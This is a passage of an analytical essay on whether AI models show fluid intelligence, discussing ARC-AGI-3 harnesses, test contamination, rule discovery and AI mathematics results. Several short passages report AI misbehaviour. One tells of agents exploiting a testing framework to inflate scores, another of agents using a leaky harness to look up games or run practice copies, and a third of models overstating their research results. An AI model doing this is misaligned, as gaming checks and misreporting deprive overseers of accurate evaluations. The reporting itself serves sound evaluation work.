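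An ordinary planning program could use the same formal description to solve the problem directly, with far less computation. Kambhampati and colleagues accept this objection for problems that such a program can handle, but they designed the loop for messier ones, such as planning a trip that stays within a budget and includes varied attractions. On trip planning, the loop raised scores about sixfold, although GPT-3.5 Turbo had started from only 0.7%.

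The claim in their title no longer holds, given the scores that Corrêa and colleagues reported for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But that team still used VAL to check the model's plans, because nothing guarantees that an LLM's plan is valid.

The framework's more serious limitation for fluid intelligence is that VAL needs a correct description of the rules, and Kambhampati and colleagues expect a human expert to help write one for each new domain. In an unfamiliar game, the player doesn't know the rules. A checker can then only compare a theory of the rules with the moves made so far, so a wrong theory may pass.

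### The bitter lesson

Sutton (2019) took the opposing view in *The Bitter Lesson*, arguing that in 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit growing computing power had beaten methods that build in human knowledge. In chess, for example, massive search defeated the world champion in 1997, while most researchers were trying to encode how people understand the game. He saw the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Building in knowledge helps at first, he wrote, but progress later levels off, and the breakthrough comes from search and learning on a larger scale.

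Sutton's essay recommends search as one of its two methods, so it isn't an argument against every added part. It counts more against VAL's hand-written description of Blocksworld than against the loop that uses it. Sutton also doubts that LLMs are the right system to scale up, so people who expect LLMs to absorb their harnesses adopt only part of his position.

Parts built outside a model can later move inside it, as step-by-step reasoning did. It began as a way for outside researchers to prompt GPT-3, and OpenAI later trained the behaviour into o1. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation recounts this history and expects the most general ideas from today's harnesses to end up inside models in the same way.

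### Telling an agent what to build

If models are absorbing these parts, instructions to build them should matter less as models improve. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, tested this on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3. An earlier agent of Rodionov's had combined several mechanisms, and nobody could tell which of them helped. The new study used four versions of one coding agent, each with more requirements than the last:

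- The text version had to keep a written description of the game's rules.
- The program version also had to maintain a runnable model of the game and code for planning.
- The simplifying version also received regular prompts to replace special cases with general rules.
- The checking version also had to reproduce every recorded screen exactly, cell by cell. It received templates and programs that replayed past moves and reported mismatches.

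All four versions could write and run code at any time, so the text version could build a simulator, but it wasn't told to keep one. Each version played each game once at each setting. Rodionov later updated the harness and ran only the text and checking versions with GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Model and reasoning effort | Text | Program | Simplifying | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2% | 33.5% | 30.6% | 39.2% |
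| GPT-5.4, extra-high | 40.7% | 44.7% | 53.1% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9% | 51.2% | 58.4% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5, extra-high | 72.5% | 69.7% | 73.1% | 74.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high | 92.3% | not tested | not tested | 99.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 96.0% | not tested | not tested | 98.8% |

Requiring a program lowered the score in three of four settings. The version with checking always scored highest, but at the highest effort tested with GPT-5.5 and with Sol, it led the text version by under 3 points and used about three times as many tokens, weighted by price. Changing the model and its reasoning effort had a far larger effect, raising the average score of the four versions from 34% to 73%. At maximum effort, Sol with only the text requirement finished all 183 levels in 41% fewer moves than the human baseline.

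The small differences are unreliable because one game can shift an average by up to 4 points. On the game r11l, the checking version with GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort got stuck and scored 4.8%, while the text version scored 90.6%. That game alone lowered the checking version's average by more than its lead. Sol also came out after the games became public, so its training data may have included them.

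Zeng and colleagues removed parts of Schema and found a much larger benefit from programs, but they tested only the ten hardest games and used a different model. The two studies are compatible if a good agent writes a program when it needs one, because requiring it to maintain one in every game would then waste effort on the easy games.

### Harnesses that models write for themselves

A stronger form of the absorption view is that a model can design the whole harness. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) gave models a nearly empty code repository and told them to build a system for playing ARC-AGI-3 games. Each model played using the harness it had built. After five development games, it received the scores, costs and records of play, and could rewrite anything. Each model went through this revision step twice. They then tested all three versions on 20 other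 public games, whose results the model never saw.

They repeated the process three times for each of nine combinations of model and reasoning effort, producing 27 harnesses. The first versions averaged 24.5% on the 20 games, with scores from 0% to 97%. After two revisions the average was 27.3%. The gain of 2.8 points has a 95% interval from −1.4 to 7.4, so there may have been no real improvement. Fifteen harnesses got better and twelve got worse. On the five development games the average gain was 8.4 points, which suggests much of what the models learned was specific to those games.

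GPT-5.6 Sol made one of its own harnesses worse when it replaced a continuing conversation with separate calls and a short memory. The cost fell from $31.39 to $7.18 a game, but the score fell from 44.0% to 22.0%. The change in effect recreated the forgetting that had held Sol back in ARC Prize's standard harness. Sol had been told to keep costs down, but to put a high score first.

The models could have kept an earlier version, but none did, and even the smallest revision added or removed 84 lines of code. Keeping whichever version scored best on the development games would have raised the average gain to 4.5 points. Lehmann and Vahdati thought of that rule after seeing the results, so it still needs a fresh test. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) found larger gains on ARC-AGI-3 when the harness could adapt during the game it was playing, which avoids having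 to carry lessons from one game to another.

People still design better harnesses than most models do. Claude Opus 5's revised harnesses averaged 40% at extra-high effort, whereas the same model scored 100% on every public game in Tycho, a harness that Lehmann and Vahdati developed with a colleague. Tycho keeps a full record of play, while the harnesses Opus built called the model only 14 to 18 times a game. The comparison somewhat favours Tycho, because its developers used all the public games to choose its final design.

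GPT-6 Astra was an exception. The harnesses it built scored between 92.6% and 97.6%, but it gained little by building them, since it scored 99.9% on the private games in a simple harness that preserved its reasoning.

Lehmann and Vahdati swapped some harnesses and players to find out whether weak results came from the harness or the player. Harnesses built by Sol did not help two weaker models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, so those models' own play was limiting their results. Harnesses built by Claude Sonnet 5 scored close to zero even with Sol playing, so Sonnet's weak results came at least partly from its harnesses.

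Newer models may be better engineers. *Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gave agents six hours to build a coding harness from scratch, with no internet access and only Python's standard library. Claude Opus 5.5 produced one that matched or beat Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial harness, at writing low-level code for graphics processors and fixing bugs. The model also matched or beat human-built systems on the benchmark's other five tasks, while the other ten agents averaged less than half its overall score. But Opus 5.5 was working inside Claude Code, so a harness made by people helped it build the new one.

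Whatever scores the result still has to stay outside the system's control. Zhou and colleagues found that an agent's code could exploit weaknesses in a standard testing framework to raise its score without doing the task, so they had to write a more secure one. In Rodionov's work, an early version of the test harness leaked enough information for an agent to identify the game, search the web for it, or start a second copy to practise on without using up moves.

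### What GPT-6 Astra wrote

In the standard harness, Astra's notes on the ARC-AGI-3 games amounted to a symbolic model of them, though nobody had told it to build one. ARC Prize published several examples. In the game s5i5, Astra wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered plan for changing the lengths of the parts coloured 8 and 10. The note "rotate=(49,18)" records where to click to turn something. In another game, "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" means that the player is at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west.

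Other models had written similar notes, but ARC Prize found Astra's more precise and more compact. ARC Prize describes the notation as an algebraic shorthand, not a full programming language. A computer can't run it, so Astra had to work out the consequences of each rule in its own reasoning.

In the *PRO-LONG* harness, where it could run code, Astra went further and wrote programs to read the board, simulate the game and search for plans. In the game tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, it first wrote a program to find routes, then one for combat, and then one to model the patrols. A fourth program compared predictions with what happened. These programs are close to the parts that Schema's designers built by hand, but Astra wrote them to suit the game it was playing.

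This is good evidence that a strong model can design its own search and checking. It doesn't show that the model can do without outside parts, because Fox and colleagues supplied the log of past moves and the computer that ran the programs. But a scientist who writes her own software also relies on a computer that someone else built, and few people would credit the computer with her discoveries.

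### What counts as the system's own ability

How to score such a system is a harder question. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation kept all harnesses off its official ranking, arguing that they may contain human intelligence that would be counted as the model's. To show how easily this can happen, it released a harness that scored 100% on every public game by replaying a person's moves.

The foundation also cited the Duke University harness, which raised Claude Opus 4.6's score to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87 but left it at 0% on bp35. The foundation took this as clear evidence that such harnesses don't transfer to unseen games.

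That conclusion is too strong. The Decoder described tr87 as known and bp35 as unfamiliar, but neither was among the three public games the Duke team had worked on, so the success on tr87 is also a case of transfer. The game bp35 also seems unusually hard. In Rodionov's study, GPT-5.4 scored below 2% on it in six of eight runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol later finished it at maximum effort with only the text requirement. Opus 4.6 may have been too weak for that game.

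Chollet defended the ban by arguing that ordinary people solve the games without special help, so a general intelligence should too. In July, after OpenAI's tests of its memory settings, he relaxed the ban for general settings that all of a company's customers can use. But The Decoder reports that he still rejects any harness made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. ARC Prize also leaves tools such as code execution off unless it declares otherwise.

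The rule fits Chollet's definition of intelligence, which counts built-in knowledge against a system. It also permits a program that Astra writes during a game, because the knowledge in it comes from Astra. But whether a part is allowed depends on where it came from as well as what it contains. *PRO-LONG*'s log holds no knowledge of any game's rules, and Fox and colleagues also used it for NetHack, but it grew out of work on ARC-AGI-3. If a company added the same log to its general service, it would presumably be allowed, although the model playing the games would be no more intelligent.

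OpenAI replied that a benchmark always measures the set-up as well as the model. The same is true of tests for people. An exam that allows calculators tests different abilities from one that forbids them, and neither reveals the student's "real" score. ARC Prize tries to give people and machines the same procedure, and its human players had no scratch pad or code interpreter, so it is right not to compare Astra's sandbox results directly with theirs. The fair comparison would be with people who had a computer and time to write programs, and ARC Prize did not test anyone that way.

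## Do high scores show fluid intelligence?

A high test score is evidence of fluid intelligence only if the problems were new to the solver and it solved them by working out the rule. There is now reason to doubt both conditions for the static ARC puzzles. Scores on the interactive games are stronger evidence, and the 2026 mathematics results are stronger still, because a solver can't have practised on the answer to an unsolved problem.

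### Practice that covers the test

The ARC Prize Foundation explains in *ARC-AGI-3* how a developer can prepare a model for hidden puzzles without seeing them. The model writes and solves new puzzles of the same type, and a program checks the solutions. The model then trains on the reasoning that led to the correct solutions, and the process repeats. ARC puzzles suit this method because a program can check a grid exactly. The foundation thinks the process can produce millions of puzzles, enough to leave a model with little or nothing to work out during the test.

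A model could score high on puzzles it has never seen while relying mostly on crystallized ability. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that every rule in a test chains three of 100 basic operations, which makes a million possible rules. If a developer generates three million training puzzles with random rules, any particular rule has a 95% chance of appearing at least once. A model that meets a hidden puzzle has then probably practised its exact rule on other shapes. If rules have four steps, there are 100 million of them, and three million puzzles cover only about 3%. But the model has still practised nearly every three-step piece, so it only has to add one step.

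The foundation's published evidence that this happened to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 is that Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colour code unprompted. This is good evidence that Gemini knew the test's conventions but weak evidence of mass practice, because Gemini could have learned the code from the public puzzles and discussions of them.

Covering a test with synthetic puzzles is also harder than it looks from the arithmetic, because a generator may produce the wrong kind of rule. Nguyen and Trinh's 95,993 synthetic puzzles, for example, did not improve NVARC's model. But Cognizant's small transformer solved 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles after training only on ARC grids, so even a small network can score high through practice on one kind of puzzle.

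The foundation addresses this by making its private test sets different in kind from anything public, as it did with most of the private ARC-AGI-3 games. A model then can't reuse the rules of the public games, but a developer can still train it on many other games that come without instructions.

### Games that developers had less reason to target

If a model scores high on a benchmark because it has practised that kind of game, it should gain less on similar games that attract less attention. Soon after Claude Opus 5 set a record on ARC-AGI-3, Guanghan Ning tested it on Witness, his private set of interactive puzzle games. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 scored 43.4, statistically tied with Claude Fable 5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. On ARC-AGI-3, it had scored 30.2%, against about 20% for Anthropic's Fable models. Its gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was also far smaller on Witness than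 on ARC-AGI-3.

Two of the Witness games suggest why. In a puzzle built from common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, so it must have recognised the type of game from the opening screen. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. Ning thought these results were consistent with training on games of the same genre, although they can't establish what data Anthropic used. ARC-AGI-3's format was already public when Anthropic developed Opus 5.

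Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one weak result on an unusual game could be an isolated regression, and that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite scoring far lower overall. He added that the conventional puzzle may not test novelty at all. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the ARC-AGI-3 figure comes from one reasoning setting because there was little time for testing. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had made broader gains on Witness, though much smaller ones than on ARC-AGI-3.

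Ning compared this to coding, where models first saturated small benchmarks such as HumanEval, then did well in regularly updated competitions, and now work as coding agents. If he is right, training on tasks similar to a test's inflates the score at first, and the wider ability catches up later. A high ARC-AGI-3 score would then overstate that ability but still be an early sign of it.

*DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) describes 70 hand-made games displayed as short strings of text, so that a player's vision hardly matters. In one, the player picks up an item that builds a bridge, then meets a barrier too wide for the bridge. Many games have a sandbox for experiments, where the player can discover that standing on a certain symbol triples the bridge's length. The researchers keep 49 of the games private.

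Claude Opus 5 won 50 of the 70 games (71.4%), the best result among the eight models that played them all. Zeng and colleagues note that the best model won 40% of the games on the two hardest of the seven tiers. At least one person had beaten every game on the first attempt.

That human result is less impressive than it sounds. The players were mostly people who enjoy puzzles, some spent more than an hour on a game, and a game counted as solved if any one of them beat it. Counted the same way, the models together solved 57 of the 70 games, including 9 of the 20 in the two hardest tiers. Battleday and colleagues also sorted the games into tiers by their difficulty for machines, so low machine scores in the hardest tiers are partly a result of the sorting. Still, at least one person solved each of the 13 games that none of those models solved.

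Battleday and colleagues also ran a test that separates finding a rule from using it. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a short description of each game's rules and winning condition, but no strategy. It won 69 of the 70 games, compared with 18 when it had to discover the rules. Gemini could therefore play nearly all of these games, but it often failed to discover their rules. A score on ARC puzzles alone can't separate the two abilities this clearly.

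Low scores can mislead too. Battleday and colleagues rewrote five public ARC-AGI-3 games as text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of all five in about as many steps as people take. The same model had scored 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3 in March, according to The Decoder. Turning a screen into a short string requires deciding which shapes count as objects, so the researchers had already done part of the player's work. But Gemini was plainly better at finding rules than its 0.37% score suggested.

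Newer models have narrowed the DiG-bench gap. Without Schema, GPT-6 Astra won 19 of the 21 public games, including four of the six from the hardest tiers. Those games had been public since August, so the model may have had some practice on them. They don't seem easier than the private ones, because Gemini won about the same share of each.

Battleday and colleagues suspect that companies now train models on so many game-like environments that a short new game often falls between games the model has practised on. Like Chollet, they call this interpolation. But practice on many rules can also teach a general method, as it did for Garg and colleagues' small transformers. A model that can discover the rules of a new hand-made game has probably learned such a method for games of that length. The 13 unsolved games and the odd combinations in Witness are evidence that the method was limited in last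 summer's models.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

ARC answers are scored only on the output grid, so a solver with the wrong rule gets full marks if its grid happens to match. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025), Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute therefore asked solvers to state their rule as well. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles in the ARC format, each focused on one of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside". They sorted the stated rules by hand into those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the demonstrations some other way, and those that didn't fit.

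In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by colour number, and removing the first two. This rule fit all the demonstrations but gave the wrong answer on the test. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of the row. Claude Sonnet 4 proposed finding the least frequent numbers and returning the second smallest, which gave the right answer. The numbers are arbitrary labels for colours, so a rule like this can break when the labels change.

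The table shows the results when the models received the grids as numbers and could run Python code.

| Solver | Correct grids | Share of correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% |
| People | 73.0% | about 7% |

o3 scored slightly above people, but only about 55% of its attempts combined a correct grid with the intended rule. The share of people's correct grids that relied on unintended rules is less certain than it looks, because another 19% came with rules that were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those grids relied on unintended rules, the human share would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. If their rules were like the ones the researchers could classify, which seems more likely, it would be about 9%.

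People also saw coloured pictures, so they couldn't sort by colour number. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people might take similar shortcuts if they saw the numbers, which nobody has tested. Their study is better evidence that o3's score overstated its grasp of the concepts than that people wouldn't make the same mistake.

The rule a model states is probably the one it used, since the output grid followed from the stated rule in over 90% of the cases the researchers examined, whether the answer was right or wrong. When the puzzles were shown as pictures instead of numbers, o3's accuracy instead understated what it had grasped. It stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but produced the correct grid for only 29.2%.

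The three models in the study date from 2025, and newer ones may take fewer shortcuts. Preliminary experiments by the same group suggest that models have also overfitted to the usual number code in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. A game is a better check on shortcuts than a single grid, because each new level tests the rule again. Opus 4.7 passed one level of the game ka59 by acting on a false belief that a click teleported its character, but it didn't pass the next level.

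Logical proofs allow a stricter check, since a program can inspect every step. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, had 24 models write and check proofs in a very simple logical language. The statements have no subject matter, so the researchers regard the tasks as tests of fluid intelligence. In one of the proof-writing tasks, OpenAI's o3 solved 22% of the problems and o4-mini solved 6%, although o4-mini is credited with 99.5% on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition. Logic textbooks are presumably in the training data, so learned knowledge can still help, but a model can't solve the problems just by remembering facts about numbers or shapes.

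They also found that models often write a proof containing a bad step and then reject the same step when they see it alone. For example, a model might infer "not B" from "A or B" and "A" in the middle of a long proof, which is an error because A and B may both be true. The same model might correctly call the inference invalid when asked about it directly, so it knows the rule but doesn't apply it reliably. Even the best models in the study did this often, including on tasks where they scored well.

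### What a solution costs

ARC Prize's definition of AGI requires a machine to learn as efficiently as a person, so the price of a solution may matter. GPT-6 Astra's run on ARC-AGI-3, which scored 99.9%, cost $18,817. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Agents & Tool Use* reports that the set has 55 games, so the run cost about $342 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers $12.78 an attempt, plus $5 for each game they finished.

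On those figures, Astra cost about 27 times as much as a person. But Astra finished nearly everything, while people finished 42% of their published attempts at the public games. At that rate, each game a person finishes costs $12.78/0.42 + $5, or about $35, and Astra costs roughly ten times as much. The private games are harder, so people probably finish fewer of them, which would narrow the gap further.

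ARC Prize suggests that energy is a fairer comparison, because most of a tester's fee pays for their time. A brain uses about 20 watts, so a 90-minute session of about nine games takes 0.03 kilowatt-hours. At $0.20 a kilowatt-hour, that costs 0.6 cents, or 0.067 cents a game. Astra's price per game is about 500,000 times as much, but it also covers chips, staff and profit. If only 1% of it paid for electricity, the ratio would still be about 5,000.

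Neither sum includes the cost of training the model or developing the brain. A brain uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours over twenty years, which would cost $700 at the same rate. DeepSeek spent about $200,000 on computing for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning alone. But a company spreads its training costs over millions of users, while the $700 covers only one person.

Prices also change too quickly to be a good measure of intelligence. The price of matching o3-preview's best ARC-AGI-1 score fell by a factor of about 7,000 in under two years. Chollet's formula leaves out running costs and ARC-AGI-3 does not count computation, so Astra's long thinking does not lower its score on either measure. The formula does still penalize Astra for its prior knowledge.

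### Problems that nobody had solved

In the spring of 2026, *ARC-AGI-3* repeated the foundation's larger claim that, outside puzzles, reasoning models can automate a field only if the base model knows enough about it and the field gives exact feedback, as programming does. The paper added that machines capable of "paradigm-shifting innovation" were still well out of reach.

Since then, AI systems have settled several famous open problems in mathematics. A developer can't have trained a model on the solution to an open problem, so the doubts about practice puzzles mostly don't apply.

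In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be one unit apart. Four points at the corners of a unit square make four such pairs, but four points forming two unit equilateral triangles with a shared side make five. Erdős conjectured that the maximum number of such pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. The training text must have included a good deal of writing that assumed Erdős was right, so a model that merely repeated it would have leaned towards the wrong answer.

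The invariant subspace problem concerns linear operators, which generalise rotations and stretches to spaces with infinitely many dimensions. A rotation of ordinary space leaves its axis in place. The problem is whether every bounded operator on a Hilbert space, the most familiar kind of infinite-dimensional space, must leave some smaller closed region in place, like that axis. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that constructs an operator that leaves no such region in place. Computer proof checkers accepted a formal version, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* on the mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras.

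Mathematicians had built counterexamples in other infinite-dimensional spaces by the 1980s, so Claude had earlier constructions to learn from. If that makes the result a recombination of known methods, then much of the best human mathematics is recombination too. The five-page argument is too short to be a list of checked cases, although a model may try a huge number of ideas to find such an argument.

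Faisal reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge worked with Claude to produce the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is evidence of what a person and a model can do together, but it doesn't settle how much each contributed. The Korean journalist 안 (2026), in *[오그랲] 수백 년 된 난제들이 무너진다…2026년은 특이점의 원년일까?*, reports that mathematicians are now using AI to help interpret the very long proofs that AI has produced. It may therefore take years to learn which of these proofs contain ideas that others can reuse, and reuse is one practical sign of invention.

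These results fit the foundation's two conditions, because mathematics has an enormous literature and a proof checker gives exact feedback. They fit less well with its view that reasoning models remain tied to task-specific training, unless a "task" can be as broad as proving theorems. According to Faisal, ARC Prize now says that AI can exhaustively work through open problems once someone has formalised them. People had posed all three of these problems and stated exactly what would count as a solution.

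Research on AI itself is a useful contrast, because models know its literature well and a computer can measure the results. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported, in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, that it had asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results.

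So ample knowledge and measurable results were not enough. A likely reason is that feedback is expensive. A model can discard a faulty line of a proof at almost no cost, but testing a training method means training a network, and a few thousand dollars pays for a limited number of attempts. A researcher with that budget needs good judgement about which ideas to try, and the two models had little. Overstating the results makes this worse, because a model that misjudges one experiment will choose the next one badly.

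The comparison was hard for the models because they had to match a human idea that had already succeeded, and most ideas that researchers try do not. A fairer control would give a researcher the same budget and starting point. Epoch AI also tested two newer models, which did better but did not fully solve the task. Both had already been exposed to the human method, so their results are weak evidence of an ability to invent such a method.

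MeteoWeb's *L'intelligenza artificiale supera l'uomo in creatività* (2026) describes Kombine, a benchmark that tests recombination directly. For the benchmark, 35 language models and 75 people invented concepts by connecting unrelated things. For example, a mattress harbours dust mites that feed on skin, and a blue whale carries barnacles that feed on plankton. People clean mattresses with vacuum cleaners, so the new concept is a drone that grooms whales. On blends like this, the models scored 43% and people just under 13%, mainly because people's ideas were seldom both valid and useful.

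The judges were three AI models, and when they agreed with one another, they matched human judgement only three quarters of the time. They may favour machine-made ideas. About one invented concept in five shared at least two properties with a concept that another model had invented for the same item. This was much more common in blends than in simple analogies, and models from the same company converged more than twice as often as models from different companies. The models are good at combining things, but they often make the same combination. That matters less for proving a theorem, which has to be done only once, than for research, where a field benefits from people trying different things.

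### Measuring invention

When GPT-6 Astra saturated ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize called the result a milestone but declined to call the model AGI. It pointed out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike the real world. Its next test, ARC-AGI-4, targets what ARC Prize calls the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require inventing new ideas instead of applying known ones. Faisal reports that the launch is planned for the first quarter of 2027, and Case and Danger describe the test's subject as "open-ended innovation".

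Such a test is difficult to score. The designers of an ARC puzzle or an ARC-AGI-3 game know the solution, and a program can recognise it. If the designers of a test that requires a new idea know the idea in advance, it could also be in a model's training data, as it was for the newer models in Epoch AI's test. If they don't know it, they need another way to tell a good new idea from a bad one. Epoch AI's method avoids part of this problem by measuring how much an idea improves a result, so an unexpected idea can still earn credit, but it works only where improvement can be expressed as a number.

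A low first score on ARC-AGI-4 would also need careful interpretation. The foundation designs each version to expose the remaining gap between machines and people, so it chooses tasks that current models do badly. Scores below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in March accurately measured how models performed, but poorly predicted how long they would find the games difficult.
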